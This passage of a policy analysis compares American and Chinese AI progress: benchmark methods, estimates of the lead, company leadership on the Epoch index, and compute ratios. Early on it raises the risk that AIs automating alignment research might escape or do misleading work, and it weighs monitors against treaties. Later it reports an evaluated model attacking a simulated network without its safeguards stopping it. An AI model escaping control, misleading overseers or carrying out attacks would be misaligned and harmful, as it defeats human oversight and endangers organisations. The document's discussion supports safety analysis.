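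Their halt might last for decades, and Alexander gives reasons to doubt that an agreement could survive that long. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years, by his account, and the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous AI with them in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms will also improve until people can train a dangerous model on equipment small enough to hide. The ban on algorithm research should delay that, but Alexander fears that stopping algorithmic progress entirely could require measures that look authoritarian.

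That is why Plan A uses AI to speed up alignment research. This carries a different risk, since the AIs might escape or do misleading work. Scher and colleagues would stop AI from advancing before it could automate AI research. Choosing between the plans means judging whether guards and monitors are more likely to control AIs as capable as the best human experts than a treaty is to survive for decades.

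### Whether an agreement can replace a lead

An agreement can only help if governments sign it. In May 2026, Sacks thought talks with China were worthwhile but expected them to be "a little bit limited", because each country still has to protect itself from the other. One reader told the AI Futures Project that politicians treat AI and China as separate issues and so would not see why they needed a deal. By September, Trump was firmly linking the two, but he saw the link as a reason to keep racing.

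An agreement can be worth pursuing despite its low odds, but the United States still needs a policy for the years before one is signed. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this regulation to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. But to the extent that China kept advancing, the United States would be using up its lead while it waited for China's answer.

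The lead also affects negotiations with China. If Alexander is right that China would accept a tie because it is behind, the United States has the most to offer while it is still well ahead. Using up the lead on safety work first would give China less reason to sign an agreement.

### Qian: no lead will feel large enough

Qian thinks measurement alone will not settle how large a lead the United States needs. She calls the demand for a bigger lead more a psychological problem than a capability problem. Capability indexes repeatedly show China behind, yet Americans keep finding new reasons to believe it is about to win. In her view, they often mistake China's ambitions for achievements, or its resources for capabilities.

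Talent is one example. Several prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Electricity is another. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of that.

The claim that China has more data is doubtful, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and developers in both countries start from largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Pretraining on that material is also a shrinking share of the work. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. The later stages of training need specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is much less developed.

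Sacks's estimates fit her argument. He put the lead at three to six months in early 2025 and at six to nine months in June 2026, but his opposition to strict regulation did not soften. In a clip played on a Brookings podcast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially", and he too concluded that the United States must keep its lead. If officials give the same advice whether the lead is small or large, its size probably doesn't determine their advice.

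Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China, in some cases to win government contracts or avoid regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

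The fear is sometimes reasonable. Benchmarks can miss important abilities, and someone who thinks that losing would be a disaster has good reason to want a wide margin. People can also want a longer lead without putting off a slowdown forever, since Amodei is asking for a longer lead and a slowdown at the same time. Those who want to get ahead first could answer Qian by saying in advance how many months would be enough. Anthropic did not offer its 12 to 24 months as that threshold.

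### Where the positions disagree

The case for a compute lead and the three alternatives to it rest on different estimates of how large the lead is, whether the United States can keep it, and how long safety work will take.

| Position | How long is the American lead? | Can the United States keep it? | How much time does safety need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the compute lead and spend part of it | Several months now, perhaps 12 to 24 by 2028 | Yes, by restricting chips and distillation | An extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger |
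| The lead is too thin to spend | Six to nine months in June 2026 | Yes, if the government regulates lightly | Little evidence that AI needs a slowdown imposed by government |
| No lead lasts | Two or three months in spring 2026 | No, because capability spreads despite chip controls | No estimate, but the two countries should work on safety together |
| Safety needs an agreement | About six months if the United States pauses alone | Not for long enough | About a decade under Plan A, possibly several under the stricter proposal |

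## How far ahead the leader is, and how this is measured

Published estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from almost nothing to most of a year. Much of that spread comes from how analysts measure the lead, since estimates for even a single model can differ widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about two months behind the best American models according to the company's own test results. An American model had reached the same level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular score that combines several benchmarks, 2.2 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

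Estimates of the lead depend most on the choice of tests. They also depend on the rule for converting scores into months, and nearly all of them leave out models that companies have built but not released.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark compares models poorly over several years, because early models score close to zero and a few years later every new model scores close to 100%. The ECI links many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students at the same time.

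If D is a benchmark's difficulty (the ability needed to score 50%), s is its slope and C is a model's ability, the model's predicted score is:

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 155 should score 73%, and one with an ability of 145 should score 27%. If the slope were only 0.05, the same two models should score 56% and 44%, so the benchmark would barely separate them.

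The ECI can compare two models that have not been tested on the same benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models connect those benchmarks. scaling01 prefers it to the Artificial Analysis index partly because it depends less on someone's judgment of how much each benchmark should count. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

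The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152, with a range of 149 to 157. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that range covers about seven months of progress, which is as long as the average American lead. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the range suggests, because a mistake about a benchmark's difficulty tends to move several models' scores in the same direction.

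### From scores to months

To measure how far China trails the United States, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on each day and counts the time since the best American model was at or below that level. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By this method, the gap averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

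A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, matched an American model 9.8 months older, by yaroslavvb's count. Tveit Ihle (2026) calculated in *How far behind are open models* that DeepSeek's R1, released a month after V3, reached several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had set only 4.3 months before. The two figures come from different tests, but they help explain why Sacks, speaking soon after R1 appeared, put the American lead at just three to six months.

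The measured gap also depends on how analysts decide that a follower has caught up. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026. It recalculated the index many times, each time using a random resample of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this lenient rule, the average gap was four months. It was six months when the open-weight model's main score had to be higher. The average difference in score was eight points, which the frontier takes about seven months to gain.

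The gap between open-weight and closed models is now about as large as the gap between Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Before mid-2024, Chinese models were further behind than open-weight models in general. Tveit Ihle dates the change to around the release of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

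### Why a 2.7% lead means little

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported a much smaller gap. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the American lead had shrunk to 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score.

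Arena's points work like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. For a difference of 39 points, the prediction is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would therefore prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but the 2.7% does not measure it, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores and the scale can start anywhere. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, voters would still prefer Claude 56% of the time, but its lead would fall to 1.6%. Calling one model 2.7% better is like calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because neither scale has a true zero.

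The Next Web also compares the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. The earlier figures are differences between test scores, while the 2.7% is a fraction of an Elo rating, so comparing them does not measure how much the gap has shrunk. Arena votes may also understate differences on hard tasks, because when both models answer an easy question correctly, voters can only choose between them on style.

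Bloomberg Intelligence published a similar figure on 5 October 2026. It estimated that the best Chinese models were 3% behind, down from about 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The estimate is based on LiveBench, which scores models from 0 to 100. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

LiveBench scores can be compared as percentages because the scale has a true zero. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 out of 100, about 3% below Anthropic's 83.4. But the difference between two scores near the top of a test can't be large. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14% more. Neither percentage shows how long DeepSeek would need to gain the missing 2.3 points. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

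### Public and private tests

Developers can prepare a model for a public test, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in its training data. Private tests make this harder. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro almost matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97% against 100% on one set of competition problems. It was much further behind on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where it scored 44% against 78%. It also scored 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles that the testers had mostly kept private, and 32% against 71% on hacking challenges.

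CAISI combined these results using a simpler version of item response theory that has no slopes. On its scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

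The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady gap, whereas CAISI shows a widening one. CAISI's choice of subjects does affect the result. Hacking and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did badly, make up two-fifths of the weight, and a test of mathematics alone would have shown hardly any gap. But CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results, and Tveit Ihle, who does not work for CAISI, found a similar gap on private tests.

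Tveit Ihle used 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Each benchmark had a series of thresholds, usually one for every five percentage points. The gap at each threshold was the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both gaps had grown since early 2025.

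The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up can lower those models' scores. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold by luck. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which could have made closed models look better than they were.

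Still, Tveit Ihle suspects the gap in real work is even larger than on private tests, because developers train their models on the kinds of tasks that appear in tests. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* makes a similar argument about distilled models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than on uncommon tasks. Epoch AI also thinks its four-month figure for open-weight models may be too low, partly because these models do worse on private tests.

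### Kimi K3

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the model seemed to have caught up with the leaders. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of web design and coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In the results Moonshot published for 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or very long documents.

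On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, and Kimi K3 was good at both. On the ECI, its preliminary score of 155.5 put it about five months behind. It did badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 trusts the ECI figure more because the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

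Both figures are backward-looking. For a forward-looking one, scaling01 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April, would score 161 on the ECI, 5.5 points above Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would need almost five months to close the gap. More than three months had already passed since the launch, so Moonshot would match Mythos Preview about eight months after its release. Using a trend line fitted to Moonshot's earlier models, scaling01 got 8.6 months, and the same method gave 8.8 months for Moonshot's Chinese rival Z.ai. Both are shorter than the 11 months from the trend for all Chinese developers together.

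These forecasts are rough, because the score for Mythos Preview could be from 158 to 166. But in December 2026, eight months after the launch, 80,000 Hours still expected that a Chinese model as good as Mythos would arrive "within months". If no Chinese developer had matched it by then, the forward-looking gap was at least eight months.

In tests of hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the best Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* reports that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. So Chinese models were catching up on this measure, while Tveit Ihle found open-weight models falling further behind on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes Kimi K3's results as consistent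 with the four-to-seven-month estimate.

Those results come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another, models tried to exploit 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models ran their own code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

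A model a few months behind the leader can lack a dangerous ability that the leader has. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In earlier tests, the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so attacks on real companies would be harder.

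### Models that companies have not released

Dating models by their release understates the American lead if American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, although scaling01 notes that this version may have differed from the launched one. Fable 5, which scores about the same on the ECI, was released on 9 June. An analyst who used that date would have the United States reaching this level up to three and a half months too late.

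The correction depends on how long developers in both countries wait before releasing their models. If American companies hold models back for three months and Chinese companies for one, the measured lead is two months too short. ChinaTalk makes this correction. scaling01 suggests that longer safety testing in the United States might account for about one month.

Delays can also make China appear to catch up when it has not. Suppose American companies start holding each model back for three months longer while development in both countries continues as before. The measured American lead will shrink by up to three months, even though the best models inside the companies are just as far ahead. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 looked close in July 2026 partly because American companies were holding back their strongest models while the legal rules for releasing them were uncertain.

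### Estimates from autumn 2026

Most later estimates of the lead in months are fairly close together. 80,000 Hours reported that the best Chinese models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier, in line with ChinaTalk's estimate. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a higher figure of up to nine months, citing pressure on Chinese developers from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

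| Date in 2026 | Source | Gap | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | The Business Times, reporting Bloomberg Intelligence | 3% | Difference between the best LiveBench scores |
| 27 November | Ahmed | Up to nine months | How far behind Chinese models may fall |
| December | ChinaTalk | Six to seven months | How far China is behind |
| December | 80,000 Hours | Six and a half months | How long ago American models had similar test scores |

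The 3% difference in score is consistent with the other estimates, because even a small difference can take months to close. Six to seven months is close to Epoch AI's average estimate of the lead since 2023, so the American lead at the end of 2026 was roughly its usual size.

### Which measure matters for safety

A government planning a slowdown needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower would take to catch up from the day the slowdown starts, with unreleased models included. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it was on trend to match Mythos Preview in a little over five months. If American companies had a better unreleased model by July, the usable lead was longer than five months.

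Such a government should also care most about the skills that speed up further AI research, which general indexes can miss. For example, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which helps researchers finish their experiments sooner. A country several months behind overall could therefore be almost level in a skill that helps it catch up.

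A lead helps prevent misuse only until an open-weight model can do the same harm as the leading model. Average scores and the gap between the best American and Chinese models are both poor guides to when that will happen. Kimi K3 was well behind the leader in hacking, but once Moonshot published its parameters, anyone with enough computing power could run a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network by itself.

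## Whether spending keeps a company in first place

The leading American companies are often only weeks ahead of each other. If heavy spending kept a company in first place, the biggest spender could build a lead and use part of it for safety. Since early 2024, no company has stayed first on the ECI for much more than seven months, and some of the heaviest spenders have never been first.

### Who has led since GPT-4

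OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but often one OpenAI model replaced another. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, first place passed between companies only nine times in that period, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI held it for 668 of the 831 days, about four-fifths of the time. Its longest spell lasted seven months in 2025, during which it released o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro.

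Some changes in first place involved gaps of less than a point. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points. In one edition of the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, and in the September edition Fable 5 led by 0.8. Either score could be wrong by about three points, so nobody can say with confidence which company was first that summer.

The time a different company took to release a higher-scoring model is a better guide to how long a leader could pause than the median of seven weeks, which includes the times when a company overtook itself. For the 16 models that led between GPT-4 and Fable 5, the median time until a rival overtook them is about three months in the September data. A rival overtook Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after only 16 days. No rival beat o3 for seven months, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 12 weeks.

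A company might not stop on the day it released its best model. If the leader had stopped on a random day between February 2024 and June 2026, a rival would have passed it after about ten weeks on average.

### First place in November 2026

Developers released models even faster in the autumn. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, bringing their total for the year to 44. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the next day, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra a week later.

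By the end of the month, the answer to which company was first depended on the test:

- Google had the top three models on Arena, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).
- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reported.
- Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, but only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models were tied, according to thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

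A company that ranks first on one of these tests and fifth on another does not have a lead it can safely rely on when planning a pause.

### Big spenders that do not lead

xAI runs the largest AI data centre in operation, according to Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026. Meta spent $72.2 billion on capital investment in 2025. Neither was near the top of the ECI at the start of September. xAI's best model scored about the same as an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and Meta's about the same as one from eight months earlier. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than both, although Chinese developers generally have far less compute. (Epoch AI has raised Kimi K3's score since its preliminary estimate of 155.5.)

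| Company | Best ECI score by 1 September 2026 | Best Arena rank, 23–29 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 5th |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | Below 10th |
| Moonshot AI | 157.3 | 22nd |
| Google | 157.1 | 1st |
| Alibaba | 156.4 | 26th |
| xAI | 156.2 | Below 10th |
| Meta | 155.2 | 4th |

The table's two columns measure different things, so Google and Meta may not have improved as much as it suggests. But both released stronger models in the autumn. On 6 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* with 68.9%, while Meta's best model had 58.2% and xAI's had 55.0%. By late November, Meta's new model, Muse Wonder, had the same Arena score as Google's third-placed model. Meta's spending may be starting to pay off, though Arena is a weak test of hard tasks.

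Google is another case that fits poorly with the claim that spending secures first place. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google had more computing power than OpenAI, yet Google led the ECI for only 39 days between February 2024 and June 2026.

But total spending is a crude measure. Meta's data centres also run Facebook and Instagram, and Google's run its search engine and serve cloud customers. A new data centre doesn't improve a company's models until researchers have had time to use it. These cases show that outspending rivals isn't enough to put a company in first place, but we can't tell from them how much a given company would gain from more research compute.

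### Training compute and rank

The compute used to train a single model doesn't reliably predict its rank either. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released less than six months earlier. GPT-5 took first place with a score of 150, while GPT-4.5 scored about 138 and never led.

The comparison with xAI is starker. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, which came out four weeks later. GPT-5 scored three points higher with less than a seventh of the training compute. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok 4.

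Much of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 came from a change of method. Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only six points a year, less than half the recent pace.

OpenAI's spending may have helped it take first place, even though GPT-5 was not the largest model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, which the figure for a final training run excludes. A company may need thousands of chips to find a method that makes the final run smaller.

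### How capability could pay for itself

The argument that a leader will stay ahead usually rests on a loop:

1. The company with the best model attracts more customers and can charge them more.
2. The revenue, and investors' hopes of more, pay for chips and data centres.
3. The extra compute lets researchers run more experiments and train better models.
4. Those models bring in still more revenue.

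If each turn of the loop made the leader's advantage larger, its rivals would fall further behind every year.

Anthropic's growth is the best example. Its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was over $65 billion by August 2026 and attributes the growth to coding and tasks that AI agents carry out. Anthropic had taken first place on the ECI in June 2026.

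But the order of events only partly fits the loop. Anthropic had also held first place twice in 2024, when its revenue was much smaller. It then went 21 months without leading the index, from September 2024 to June 2026, and much of its growth came in that period. Customers evidently paid for a model that was good at their own work, whether or not it was the best overall. Claude Mythos Preview may have put Anthropic in first place in April 2026, but the September data do not include it, and a lead that began two months earlier would hardly change this conclusion.

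So a company doesn't have to be first for the loop to work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all sell enough to pay for more chips. If they do, the loop widens the gap between them and smaller companies without determining which of the three leads.

### What weakens the loop

**Falling prices** reduce what a leader earns from each advance. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it charged two and a half times as much as it had for its previous top model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. In November Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth, and OpenAI did the same eight days later. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released that month, costs about a ninth as much as either company's top model for the same amount of output.

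Customers will pay extra for the best model only for a short time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes investors' fear that good open-weight models will turn AI into a commodity and wipe out the leaders' profit margins. By then, Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

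A company can't keep charging high prices for an old model either. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a home computer are a year or less behind the frontier. The company must therefore keep paying for research, and Epoch AI considers this expense the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable.

**Staff who change employers** take their knowledge with them, which makes it harder for a company to remain the only one that knows how to do something. Rich companies can attract researchers from poorer ones. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for the cost of living. But that advantage disappears when another rich company is bidding. Meta hired many researchers from its competitors for its new AI laboratory,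 and people also leave leading companies for smaller ones, such as France's Mistral AI.

**Outside money** lets companies keep competing when their AI products earn little. Meta can pay for data centres from advertising, Google from advertising and cloud computing, and xAI has raised money from investors. A company that falls behind can therefore avoid the research cuts the loop would predict, and may even spend more to catch up.

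Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that by the end of the year, the companies with the largest data centres would be investing more than their operations bring in. They would then have to cover the difference with savings, loans or new investment. If investors become less willing to fund AI companies, those with the most AI revenue will be in a better position than those still hoping to earn it, which could strengthen the loop.

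**Data centres take time to build**, which also delays the effect of revenue on compute. Suppose a company orders a data centre when it takes first place, and the centre takes 18 months to open. At the rate seen between 2024 and 2026, first place would pass between companies about six times before then. The company can rent chips sooner if someone has them to spare, but so can its rivals. Investors also decide what to fund long in advance, so the compute a company has today reflects what they expected of it a year or two ago.

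### Staying in the leading group

Large spending seems necessary to stay close to the frontier. Epoch AI concluded that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not fully make up the difference by inventing better methods or using the leaders' work, though a big algorithmic breakthrough might change that. Companies with more compute also run more experiments, so they are at least as likely to make such a breakthrough.

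Mistral AI shows how far a company with less compute can fall behind. Its best model in the September data came out in April 2026 and scored slightly below o1, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier. Moonshot AI did much better, coming within about five points of the leader, but it has never led. Every company that has led since 2023 has been among those with the most compute.

This evidence does not establish how much spending contributes to success, because success also attracts money. Investors gave OpenAI and Anthropic billions partly because their models were already good. Still, both companies need a great deal of compute to run experiments, and neither would be likely to stay near the front if its budget shrank to Mistral's.

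Staying first is much harder, because the other companies in the group can also afford the experiments. OpenAI came closest, holding the top spot on four-fifths of the days, and its spending probably helped. But it kept its place by releasing one improved model after another, and a lead kept that way doesn't give a company time to stop.

### How long one company can pause

A leader that stopped on its own would have had about ten weeks, on average, before another company passed it. It might have had only a few days if a rival was about to release a better model, and it could not have known for sure whether one was, because companies often keep finished models private for weeks. A six-week pause, the length of Anthropic's pretraining delay, would usually fit into such a lead, but the extra year that Amodei wants would not.

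A domestic rival would take first place long before the year was up. Whether that makes a pause pointless depends on how careful the rival is. If the rival takes the same precautions, the company that paused loses some customers, but the public may be no worse off. If not, a less careful company now has the most capable model.

Losing first place is also less damaging than it would be if the leader's advantage grew with each cycle of the loop. In August 2026 Google's best model was more than five points behind on the ECI, and by November Google led on Arena. A company that pauses for three months but keeps its chips, staff and customers may well be able to regain the lead. A year-long pause would be riskier, since customers could leave and investors might stop paying for new data centres.

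Several companies could gain more time by slowing down together. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to stop in August 2026, the companies outside the agreement would have started from further behind. xAI was about six months behind and Meta about eight, judging by the age of the American models they had just matched. These gaps are backward-looking, so they give only a rough idea of how long catching up would take. An agreement that also covered xAI and Meta would remove the nearest American rivals but leave out Moonshot AI, which was only about five months behind.

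## What extra compute buys, and whether the American advantage in chips will last

The leading American companies are too evenly matched for spending to keep any one of them ahead for long. The gap in chips between the United States and China is much larger, and the plan to widen the American lead depends on it. Estimates of the American advantage range from about 6:1 to 16:1. Even if everyone agreed on the ratio, analysts would still have to work out how many months of lead it provides.

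### Why the published ratios differ

In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to one. These shares include capacity used for research, training and serving customers. The commentary also puts the American advantage at roughly ten times, so the shares are approximate.

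Parrack's nine-to-one ratio, from October 2026, also compares the two countries. He puts the advantage of one leading American developer over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one. The ratio between developers can be smaller than the ratio between countries if more companies share the American chips.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, put the American advantage in compute at 16 to one. According to ChinaTalk, this ratio compares the compute available to the top developers in each country, including chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. Without the rented chips, the ratio would be higher. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes the same figure as a ratio of training compute, and 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries as a whole.

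The ratios of 16 to one and 3.5 to one are hard to reconcile. If they describe the same kind of company, the American group would need four or five times as many companies of that size as the Chinese group. More likely, Parrack and the Institute count different chips or different companies.

The American advantage is even larger in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. 80,000 Hours puts American production at about 50 times China's. The gap in compute available to developers is smaller because Chinese developers use many American chips, which will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

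### How a ratio becomes months

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. The follower uses equally good algorithms but has R times less compute. The follower is then where the leader was T years ago, where T is the time the leader took to grow by a factor of R:

g^T = R, so T = log R / log g

Suppose compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so g is 15. With R at 16, the lag is log 16 / log 15 years, or about 12 months. If effective compute grew 30-fold a year instead, the same ratio would give a lag of about 10 months, because the leader would have passed the follower's present level more recently.

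The lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time, about three months when g is 15. To raise the ratio from 16:1 to 32:1, the leader would have to double its chips, and its lead would grow from 12 months to 15. A lead of 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range for 2028, would require a ratio of 225:1 if it came from chips alone.

| Source | Ratio | What it compares | Lag when g is 15 |
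|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack, October 2026 | 3.5 | One leading developer in each country | 5.5 months |
| RAND, spring 2025 | 6.4 | National shares of computing capacity | 8 months |
| Parrack, October 2026 | 9 | The two countries | 10 months |
| Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk's account | 16 | Top developers, including chips rented abroad | 12 months |

The Institute estimates that a compute ratio of 16 is worth about 13 months. ChinaTalk says it based this on the historical relationship between compute and capability, rather than on assumed growth rates, and Heffernan says it measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, 13 months is about 15 points. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling of compute would have to add just under four points.

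The two methods agree if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, which is plausible and slightly slower than in the illustration. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. If compute for frontier models grew at that rate and algorithms still improved threefold a year, the lag would be over 14 months.

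Estimates from past models have their own weakness, because developers improved their algorithms in the same years that they bought more chips. An analyst has to decide how much of the progress to attribute to each, and one who attributes too much to compute will overestimate the lag.

### Comparing the formula with the measured gap

Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, which is the lag the formula gives for a ratio of about five. If the true ratio is 16, something else has shortened the lag by five or six months. The Institute thinks it is distillation, which it estimates recovers about half of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That fits the formula because the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of four is worth half as many months as a ratio of 16.

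If Parrack's company ratio of 3.5 is the right one, Chinese developers are slightly further behind than their chips alone imply, and copying isn't needed to explain their progress. The choice of ratio therefore affects both the estimated size of the American advantage and how much of China's progress analysts will attribute to copying. The more they attribute to copying, the more they will expect the United States to gain by stopping it.

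RAND gives another reason why a country with far fewer chips can stay close. Training takes only a fraction of a leading company's compute, so a developer with less compute can still make one excellent model by putting a larger share into it, though this leaves less for other experiments and for customers. RAND took this argument too far when it predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, since Chinese models were still months behind at the end of that year.

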